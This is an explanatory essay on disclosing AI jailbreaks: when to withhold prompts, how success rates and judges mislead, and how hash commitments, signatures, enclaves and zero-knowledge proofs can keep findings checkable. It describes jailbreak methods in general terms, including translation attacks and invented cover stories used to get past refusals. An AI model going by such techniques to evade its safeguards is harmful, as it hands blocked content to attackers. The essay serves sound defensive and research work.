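# Withholding jailbreak prompts and keeping the findings checkable

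## What withholding a jailbreak prompt protects and what it costs

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and many also use filters to screen what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what these safeguards are meant to block. Criminals look for jailbreaks, and so do academics, contractors and hobbyists who want to test whether the safeguards work.

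Suppose a tester finds a working jailbreak for a new model a few days after its launch. If she posts the prompt, anyone can use it to check her claim or exploit the model. If she announces the finding and withholds the prompt, she gives nobody an exploit, but nobody can check her claim. She has many options between these two, and which one makes sense depends on what she has found.

What withholding a jailbreak prompt protects depends partly on how much the jailbreak unblocks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. (Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) A narrow jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour, but it can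 still have large consequences. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model.

Testers usually express a jailbreak's reliability as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gives the blocked content, as scored by a stated judge. The judge can be a person, a script that searches for refusal phrases, or a second language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge's score is only a proxy for whether the answer meets the criterion for harm. Two studies that use different judges, or allow different numbers of tries per request, can report rates that look comparable but measure different things.

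Someone who doubts a reported jailbreak success rate can rerun the same prompts on the same model version with the same settings, or try to replicate the result with newly written prompts. If the tester withholds her prompts, only people who have them can do the rerun. Others can still attempt a replication if she has described her method well enough, but a failed replication is weak evidence against her result because their prompts may have been worse.

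### Four things a tester can hold back

A jailbreak finding has four parts: the exact prompt, the general method behind it, the harmful request it carried, and the model's answer. The tester can decide separately whether to publish or withhold each one.

The exact prompt is dangerous because it takes no skill to use, but it is also the one thing researchers must have to rerun a test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for the industry consortium MLCommons. They reserve the prompts, the reusable templates and the code for authorised auditors and researchers. They do this partly to prevent misuse and partly because, once prompts are public, a developer can train a model to refuse those particular prompts, which raises its score without strengthening its safeguards.

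If a paper describes its method but withholds the prompt, a reader with bad intentions must still write one that works. Rebuilding published attacks partly shows how much harder this is. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from the papers, with the original code where it was usable. The success rates of the rebuilt attacks differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the overshoots and undershoots nearly cancelled out (the mean difference was +0.26). For eight of the 30, the agents had only the text. All eight landed within 12 points of the published rate, six of them below it. In a separate test on five attacks, the mean success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code. So a written method helps both checkers and attackers a good deal. But papers often print their prompt templates, and the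 agents copied these word for word. The figures therefore show the effect of missing code, and the effect of missing prompts could be much larger.

Some methods are so well known that naming them gives attackers little help. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, names the general strategies that worked, all of which were already in the literature. It leaves out the exact wording of the prompts, which researchers can request.

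The harmful request often needs no protection, since many testers take theirs from public lists. Testers who write their own with an expert's help may have reason to withhold some, because a well-aimed question can show a novice which step matters. *ADVERSA* omits the descriptions of two of its objectives. Withholding a request makes it hard for a checker to judge how serious a finding is, because "the model helped with a chemical weapon" could refer to a production route or to a fact from a school textbook.

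A model's answer to a jailbreak prompt poses a different danger from the prompt because it is the blocked content itself. A criminal can use it without access to the model, and no later fix takes it back. Yet it is also the best evidence of whether the jailbreak achieved anything. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model, and scored the results with several judges. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a script that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was put the same attack at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong. Reading the answers helped, since 31 of 50 from one of the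 models merely restated the request in English. Without access to the answers, a reader would have had little basis for judging the 96% figure.

A tester can also publish some of the material and restrict the rest. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) puts the judge's scores in a public archive and the verbatim answers in a second archive with controlled access. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, and readers with permission to see the answers can also check whether the scores were fair.

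### What publication risks and what secrecy hides

The case against publishing immediately is mostly about timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that until the developer has a fix, bad actors can take a powerful jailbreak from social media and use it to harvest dangerous information. For ordinary software, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, cite a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 said attackers were using more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies already in use, so a published jailbreak can keep working on them. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and weighed it against the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

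Other researchers accept the risk of publishing. Those behind *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) released prompt templates for audit and reproduction, arguing that defenders need to see the patterns that get past current filters. They informed OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026 and were still in contact with the developers when they submitted the paper, so the templates may have reached the public before any fix did.

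Secrecy also lets mistakes survive, which is harder to see. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote that substantial exaggeration was perhaps more common than not among people who develop jailbreaks. They also found that the scoring methods of the time overstated success compared with human judgment. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% suggests that in 2026 the choice of judge can still determine the result.

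A study can also make errors unrelated to scoring, such as testing the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to a well-known model but may deliver a different one. The auditors warned several research teams that their papers' public code appeared to call such a service. The audit was not about jailbreaks, but a jailbreak study could make the same mistake, and nobody outside the team would notice if its code were private.

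Developers' claims have the same weakness. When a company calls a reported jailbreak minor or says it has been fixed, outsiders who cannot see the prompt cannot check the claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade such reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reputational interest in grading them low. Both men have had frustrating dealings with developers over jailbreaks, so they are parties to the dispute. But their point about incentives doesn't depend on their experience, since a company that wants customers gains by understating a finding, just as a tester who wants attention gains by overstating it. Keeping the prompt secret makes both kinds of misstatement harder to detect.

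### The older argument about software flaws

People in computer security debated this long before chatbots existed. Some favored full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw so that everyone who runs the software can test for it and defend themselves. The opposite policy, called security through obscurity, keeps flaws secret in the hope that attackers will not find them. According to Lent and colleagues, the field has largely rejected this secrecy because secrets are hard to keep and create a false sense of safety, and because science depends on openness.

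Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The finding stays private during that period, called the embargo, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say usually lasts a few months. They note that the finder could still warn other affected parties in confidence. They call the arrangement a "hard-won compromise" after a long struggle between researchers and vendors, with CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has taken reports since 1988, as go-between. Vendors gave up the power to suppress findings in exchange for a delay before researchers published them.

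Publishing a flaw has never guaranteed that others could check it. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that researchers tried to reproduce 150 software flaws and failed with 32. In 22 of those cases they could not set up the software, sometimes because the vulnerable version was no longer available, and in eight the report lacked necessary information.

The compromise fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A software exploit usually depends on a fault in particular code, whereas a jailbreak consists of ordinary language. Maple and colleagues observe that such attacks therefore apply to a broad range of systems. A prompt that a tester reports to one developer may also work on its competitors' models.

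It is also unclear what would count as a fix. A vendor can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw in a model may be endemic to it, and that removing it may take prohibitively expensive retraining. Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong answer to jailbreaks for a similar reason, that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. An embargo improves safety if fixes are quick, and the tester can publish when it ends, but if fixes are slow, the jailbreak may still work when the embargo runs out.

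The same prompt does not always get the same answer, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. A request that fails once may succeed on the next try. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance over 90 tries. When they tested Llama 2-7B, an old and small open-weight model, it refused all 50 harmful requests on a single try without a jailbreak. After 100 tries at each request, the stricter judge counted half of the 50 as successes. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against the reported result unless the checker knows how many tries the tester made. A screenshot of one success, if genuine, proves only that the prompt worked once.

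### What researchers do in practice

Two surveys of neighbouring research give some idea of current habits, though neither sample consists only of jailbreak studies.

Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language technology and on defences. They found the papers by keyword search in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and checked each one for statements about disclosure and for working code. None of the 80 declared coordinated disclosure. They classed 36% as "functionally closed-source", after following the links to the code and noting which were broken or led to an empty repository. Most of the papers dealt with older, freely downloadable models such as BERT, where it is unclear whom to warn or what they could do about it, so the lack of disclosure is less serious than it looks. But papers on newer proprietary models,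 including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues' concern about the missing code is also an argument against withholding. They argue that attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are short of time. They ask researchers who keep their code private to explain why.

Few do, judging by the other survey. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. They found 35 by searching the Scopus database and the other 19 through citations of two early papers. Happe coded the papers on eleven points of ethics and discussed the hard cases with Cito. Two language models then recoded all the papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed the conflicts.

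In nine of the 54 papers (17%), the researchers bypassed a model's guardrails so that their agent would work. None of the nine mentions reporting this to the model's provider. Three papers in the sample do describe contact with a provider, but about dangerous capabilities. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see the bypass as a by-product, too ordinary to report.

Twenty-one papers (39%) had made their code public, and six more (11%) printed offensive prompts without the full code. Four (7%) withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 (43%) did not mention release, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers considered the danger or just didn't get round to uploading the files.

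## Recording a finding so that others can check it later

A tester who plans to withhold her prompt can still save evidence that lets someone check her claim months later. She can collect much of it only once, because the model may soon change. What she should save depends on what people are likely to doubt.

### Four questions a checker may ask

Someone checking a finding may want to know whether the transcript is authentic, whether the same prompt works again, whether the method works for other people, and whether the output is as harmful as the tester claims. Only the second check requires the exact prompt.

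A transcript is hard to authenticate because anyone can type one. A screenshot is hardly better, since anyone can edit a web page in the browser before capturing it. The checker needs someone other than the tester to vouch for the exchange. That could be the developer, if it kept a log, or a witness who watched the test, and neither has to publish the prompt.

Rerunning a jailbreak requires the prompt, the model version, the settings and the number of tries. A trusted third party can do the rerun on the public's behalf. A successful rerun makes the transcript much more believable, although it can't show that the original exchange took place.

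Checkers have to try replicating the method to find out whether it works for other people, and the result depends on their persistence as well as on the method. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks, they did an extra round of repairs on any attack that fell more than 10 points short of its published success rate. A checker who stopped before the repairs would probably have reported more failures.

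To judge harm, a checker needs the request, the complete answer and some knowledge of the subject. A chemist can tell whether a set of instructions would work without knowing how the tester obtained them. But the chemist can't tell whether the model wrote them, so even a dangerous answer is weak evidence unless someone can vouch for the transcript.

### A published claim that others could test

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 for a jailbreak that relied on translation into Scots Gaelic. They printed an example answer that seemed to explain how to build a bomb, but cut it off during the first step.

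Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this for their 2024 paper. The request and the method were public, so they could send the same prompt again. They tested two dated versions of GPT-4 and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The answers still varied, so they printed three in full. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information about explosives. The instructions were to make a plan, gather materials and put the parts together.

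The model had complied with the request again, but the claim of harm still failed. Three answers to one question are not enough to refute a 43% success rate, but Souly and colleagues found that this jailbreak's outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent. Later tests by Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this. The attack that scored far lower with their stricter judge was also a translation attack, and Scots Gaelic was one of its four languages.

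Yong, Menghini and Bach may have cut the answer short out of caution. If they had published the full text, any reader could have seen the problem without running anything. Instead, somebody had to rerun the jailbreak to get the rest of the answer, which was possible only because the method and the request were public.

Souly and colleagues also suggest why such errors are common. They ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model trained to stop refusing. The methods that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A jailbreak can therefore get a model to comply but also worsen its answer, and the first few lines may not show this.

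### What to save on the day of the test

Small details of the set-up can substantially change an attack's success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the set-up slightly. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases in their reference configuration. A different chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, raised this to 85%. Storing the model's parameters less precisely to save memory lowered it to 71%. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the user's first message, lowered it to 47%. A checker who left out the system prompt by mistake might wrongly conclude that the original tester had exaggerated the success rate.

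The record should therefore contain at least:

- the model's full version name, the date and time, and the service through which the tester reached it
- the system prompt, the settings (such as temperature and maximum answer length) and any active tools or filters
- every prompt the tester sent, in order, including those that failed, and her rule for when to stop trying
- every answer in full
- the judge, its version and instructions, the score that counted as a success, and the results of any check by hand

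In a chat app, the tester can't see some details, such as the system prompt or the temperature. She should record these as unknown, so that a checker doesn't have to guess whether she forgot to record them.

Failed attempts are the easiest part of the record to throw away, but they show how many tries a success took. That number also affects how far to trust the judge because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, each additional try gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a success. If a judge makes that mistake 1% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one false success over 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

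Comparisons between attacks are just as sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model and found that one led by 32 percentage points. They then allowed each attack at most five answers per request, which also meant cutting the leading attack's parallel searches from five to one. That attack then trailed by 50 points. Because two things changed at once, they can't say how much of the reversal came from the limit on answers. A reader who saw only the final percentages would not have known to ask about either change.

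Even careful researchers leave gaps in their records. Fang and colleagues found that some attack papers omit how the model selected its words or how the attackers handled retries. The success rates of their rebuilt attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and because of the omissions they treat these differences as estimates. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper is about this kind of problem, drew on a thesis that does not fully specify which answers went to which judge.

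The full answers are worth saving partly because someone may want to score them again. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that the two disagreed by up to 25% on specific attacks. With the saved answers, a checker can apply a different judge or read a sample. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack. A judge may be a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, and Souly and colleagues warn that its scores may not be reproducible if the provider changes the model. They also trained a small judge that researchers can download and run themselves.

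Saving full answers is easier if some are safe to publish. Souly and colleagues chose their 313 test questions so that a non-expert with internet access could write an excellent answer within an hour. A model's answers to these questions give a criminal little that he couldn't find anyway. A tester could run her secret prompt on them as well as on more dangerous questions, and publish the safer answers in full after checking that they don't reveal the prompt.

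Delay makes a finding harder to check mainly when the jailbroken model is a hosted one. The provider can change the model, its filters or its system prompt at any time, and it can retire old versions. A developer that learns of a jailbreak has good reason to block it, so reporting the prompt may destroy the best evidence that it worked. If a rerun fails a month later, the checker often can't tell whether the tester invented the result, the tester got lucky, or the developer fixed the problem.

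Publishing the prompt doesn't guarantee that others can check the finding later, because the attack may not work on newer models. Souly and colleagues found that a well-known automated attack was effective against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the newer GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and they suspect that developers had trained newer models to resist it. An independent rerun on a hosted model therefore has to happen while the tested version is still online. This is less urgent for an open-weight model, because the tester can keep a copy of the exact model file.

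### Fixing the record with a commitment

A tester can commit to the exact contents of her record on the day of the test without showing it to anyone. She does this by publishing a hash of the record, which is a short string that a public procedure called a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string, or to recover a hard-to-guess file from its string.

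For a prompt *m*, she would proceed as follows:

1. She saves the prompt in a file exactly as she sent it.
2. She has her computer generate a salt *s*, which is a long random number, for instance of 256 bits.
3. She joins the salt and the prompt end to end, calculates the hash *C* = *H*(*s* ‖ *m*), and publishes *C* somewhere that an outsider will record the date.
4. When she is ready, she releases *s* and *m*. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with *C*.

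The salt matters because people can guess short prompts. If a tester publishes the hash of "please answer anyway" without a salt, an attacker can take a list of 10,000 common words, which allows 10,000³ (a trillion) three-word phrases, and hash each phrase until one matches. A match confirms that he has found the prompt. At a billion hashes per second, which a single graphics card can reach, the search takes at most about 17 minutes.

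With a 256-bit salt, someone guessing the prompt would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10^77 possible values for each phrase he tries. A longer prompt can need this protection too if it is a well-known template with a few words changed. The tester must keep the salt secret until she reveals the prompt, and she must not lose it, because without it she can't show that the prompt matches the hash. She should also leave the file alone, since a text editor that silently changes a line break will change the hash.

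A commitment proves that the text existed by a certain date and has not changed since. The date is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. Anthropic uses commitments for flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger listed 7,349 hashes for findings it had reported or planned to report. But the "date committed" beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or first listed the hash. A sceptic would therefore want a dated copy of the ledger saved by someone else.

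A commitment doesn't prove that the prompt works, because the tester can commit to any text. It also doesn't prove that she reported her failures, because she could commit to fifty prompts and later reveal only the one that worked. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this kind of selection. If the company withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list with a mark, so readers can count the findings it dropped. A tester could likewise publish all her commitments in one numbered list, though nobody would know about prompts she never listed.

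It makes sense to commit to the whole test record as well as the prompt. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the file behind each hash contains a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and other details. It also contains a separate hash of the proof-of-concept, the working demonstration of the flaw. When the company releases the file, readers can check the report against the ledger even if they never receive the demonstration.

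A jailbreak tester could use this design by hashing the prompt, the requests, the answers and the settings separately, each with its own salt, and then publishing a hash of the list of hashes. Later she could show the answers to a chemist while keeping the prompt private. The chemist could confirm that she hadn't edited the answers since the test, but not that they came from the model.

### Proving what a hosted model answered

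A tester can make a commitment alone, but she needs someone else to vouch for what a hosted model answered. The model's parameters are private, so no outsider can repeat the calculation. Saving the encrypted traffic doesn't prove the answer either. The server proves its identity with a digital signature at the start of a secure web connection, but after that both sides protect their messages with shared secret keys. The tester has those keys, so she could have forged any message that appears to come from the server.

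The provider could make its model's answers verifiable by signing them. A digital signature requires a private key that only the provider holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The provider would sign the answer together with the model version, the time and a salted hash of the prompt. The tester could then publish the signed answer and withhold the prompt, and the provider could not later deny that its model wrote the answer. The signature would authenticate that exchange, but it would not show how many other tries had failed. Signing also requires the cooperation of the provider, which may not like what the tester found. Signed transcripts for jailbreak reports appear to be only an idea so far.

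A notary, a third party that joins the tester's secure connection, can replace the provider. It holds part of the secret keys, so the tester can't forge the server's messages, but it doesn't see their content. Afterwards the notary signs a record of the session, and the tester chooses which passages to reveal. Working software exists, including the open-source TLSNotary, but using it for jailbreak claims is again a proposal. The checker must trust the notary not to collude with the tester. The notary can also confirm only what the server sent, so if an unofficial service passes off a cheap model as a famous one, the notarised transcript will name the wrong model.

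A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. The computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside it, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. With an open-weight model, a tester could load the model, the judge and her secret prompt into an enclave, then publish a signed result such as "the prompt with this hash succeeded in 83 of 100 tries". With a hosted model, a program in the enclave could contact the provider and sign the answer. The tester would never hold the connection's keys, so others could rely on the enclave's signature instead of trusting her.

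Cloud companies already rent out machines with enclaves, although using them to certify jailbreaks is still a proposal. The checker would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. A dishonest tester could also run the same program ten times and publish only the best result, unless something outside her control counted the runs.

For now, the most practical witness is probably a person the checker trusts, who can watch the test or, better, send the prompt from their own account and save the answers. This requires showing that person the prompt, which the more elaborate tools are designed to avoid.

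### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a person show that she knows something without revealing it. For a software flaw, she proves that she has an input that makes a particular program misbehave. She runs the program on her secret input using software that turns every step into mathematics and condenses the result into a proof. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the input except that it makes the program misbehave.

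In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool of this kind to help analysts whose private reports a vendor might otherwise ignore. They demonstrated it by producing proofs for flaws that were already well known in earlier versions of widely used software, including Heartbleed, which leaked information from the encryption library OpenSSL.

The method works only if everyone agrees on what program is running. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could prove that a series of transactions would drain funds on the Ethereum blockchain while revealing only the state before and after. Because the proof follows the same rules as the live network, it guarantees that the exploit would work if someone replayed it.

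A tester can't produce such a proof for a hosted model, because she doesn't have the parameters and so can't run the calculation. Only the provider could. She has what she needs for an open-weight model, but the amount of computation is a problem. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment it writes, and the proof has to account for all of them.

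Google's quantum computing researchers designed quantum circuits that would let a future quantum computer break the encryption behind many cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than earlier designs. In March 2026, they published zero-knowledge proofs that the circuits existed but kept the circuits themselves secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let third parties verify the claims without learning sensitive details of the attack. A public program took the secret circuit as its input, tested it on 9,024 random cases and counted the resources the circuit used.

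About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company found mistakes in Google's checking program and wrote a fake circuit to exploit them. The program failed to count some of the circuit's instructions and accepted others that no quantum computer could carry out. The forged proof passed Google's verification with a count of zero for the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.1 million for Google's best circuit. Google has since fixed the program, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

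Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions. The company concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. The systems that produce these proofs can also be faulty. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in such systems, and the maintainers have since patched them all.

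A proof about a jailbreak would have a further weak point, because the checking program would have to include a judge that classifies the answer as harmful or harmless. Even without a bug in the code, a dishonest tester could produce a mathematically sound proof of a false claim by finding an answer that the judge classifies as harmful but an expert would dismiss.

*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others rebuilt Google's circuits and improved on them within about two months. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, wrote that the team hadn't expected the proofs "to survive the year". Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show people how urgently they need to patch but can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders rely on the technical details.

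## Deciding whether publishing the prompt would add danger

Once her record is safe, the tester can estimate how much harm publishing the prompt would add. Only this added harm counts against publication. Much of the danger may already exist, because attackers may have another tool that does the same job or another jailbreak that works as well. The estimate depends on who would gain the prompt, what they could do with it that they can't do now, and how long it would keep working.

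Skilled attackers gain least from a published prompt because they can write jailbreaks themselves. Publication mostly helps people who want the blocked content but lack the skill or patience to get past the safeguards. The added danger depends on the content. Someone who can't write a jailbreak probably can't finish a half-working exploit, but they may be able to follow complete instructions or start a model that carries out the attack by itself.

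Publishing a prompt gives attackers extra time to use it, until the developer blocks it or attackers would have found it on their own, whichever comes first. If blocking it takes *F* days after publication and finding it would have taken *R* days, attackers gain min(*F*, *R*) days. If they would have needed months to find it and the developer can block it in two weeks, they gain about two weeks. If the developer can't block it and nobody else is likely to find it, the extra time has no clear end.

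A developer under pressure can fix a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that the company trained within 18 days of the government order against the model. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which makes the model less useful to other users.

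The tester should estimate the benefits of publication in the same way. If she posts the prompt, companies that build products on the model can test them, other developers can check their own models, and the public learns how well the safeguards hold. But a private report could give developers most of what they need, and a redacted one could warn the public. The main added benefit of posting the prompt is that anyone can check the claim without asking permission.

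*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* is one tester's account of this decision. The jailbreak resulted from the tester's work generating synthetic data for safety research in August 2025. The tester later worried that a post about it might let a malicious actor reconstruct a similar attack, and so published only a limited version. Before publishing, the tester reported privately, from September 2025 onwards, to the developers that had a channel for such reports.

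### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after a dispute over how serious a Fable 5 jailbreak was, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale is mainly meant to help developers and governments decide how urgently to respond, but a tester can also use its four axes when considering whether to publish a prompt.

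*Capability gain* is how much a successful jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty supposed software flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

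*Breadth* is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover every step.

*Ease of weaponization* is how little work remains for an attacker who already knows the technique. A jailbreak that works with a single prompt scores high, and one that needs many retries and skill at prompting language models scores low. A jailbreak may give expert hackers real help but be too fiddly for most of them to use, or it may be simple to use but only help beginners.

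*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this but can be higher, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if it combines dangerously with other known jailbreaks, or if no fix is likely soon.

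Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the capability gain would have been considerable, assuming no other tool could find it. The same finding today would add no capability and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

A tester who relies on the scale therefore needs to know what else is available on the day she publishes, including other AI models. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed no unique capability because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the jailbreak's severity as still contested in late June.

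By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says it scores four comparable axes from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

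### How publication changes the rating

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak after months of specialist work and tells only the developer. It scores 0 for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. If she posts it online, it gets the highest score, although the model and the prompt haven't changed.

Under the Forum's point values, for example, the jailbreak might score 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, because finding it took a great deal of computing time. The total is 5. Publishing the prompt would let anyone look the technique up, which alone would raise ease of discovery to 3 and the total to 8, before any adjustment for the ceiling.

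Anthropic's draft gives full marks to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An easily found jailbreak is harder to score because it can fit both descriptions. If it gets full marks for being easy to find, publishing it can't raise its rating any further. That reading seems more sensible for deciding whether to publish, since one person's secrecy gives little protection when others can quickly find the same prompt.

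The sum can also understate the danger of a narrow jailbreak, which scores low on breadth even if the one thing it unblocks is terrible. For a cyberattack, the assessor can correct for this by raising the final level. But the draft covers only cyber, and in biology or chemistry a single narrow answer could be the main danger. A tester who finds such a jailbreak can use the four questions, but she should not add up the answers and treat a low total as permission to publish.

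The scale is also largely the work of companies whose products it rates. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this point in its title. Techzine still agrees with Anthropic that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, though it admits that its knowledge is very limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading reports in private, but they support the scale and want equivalents for other catastrophic risks. A published scale at least lets a tester dispute a particular score.

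### Whether attackers use published jailbreaks

Evidence on this is thin, and much of it comes from the companies whose models the attackers use. In January 2025 Google's threat analysts published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a review of how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used its Gemini models. They found a handful of low-effort attempts to use publicly available jailbreak prompts, none of which got past the safety controls. One hacking group used such a prompt to request code for a denial-of-service tool, which floods a website with traffic, and gave up after Gemini refused.

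In a follow-up in November 2025, Google described hackers who invented their own cover stories. After an initial refusal, one group got help by claiming to be taking part in a hacking contest. Attackers who can do this don't depend on testers to publish prompts.

However, Google could count only the attempts it noticed. A public prompt that worked well might have left nothing suspicious in the logs, and the company has an interest in reporting that its safeguards held. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites over a year. Five of these reached a 95% attack success rate against the ChatGPT models of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Developers may respond faster now, but the study shows that a public prompt can keep working for months after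 the developer could have read it.

Violent and criminal groups have also reportedly misused jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. Neither example shows where the jailbreaks came from, but a reliable public prompt would save work for instructors who need training material.

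The number of malicious users doesn't help much in deciding whether publishing a prompt would add danger. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total doesn't show how many of the users needed a jailbreak, or how many of those copied one from the internet.

Researchers know more about disclosing ordinary software flaws, though these are an imperfect analogy for jailbreaks. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. If jailbreaks behave similarly, publishing a prompt mainly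 makes misuse happen earlier, before a fix is in place. That is bad for a hosted model, because an effective fix would have prevented the later misuse.

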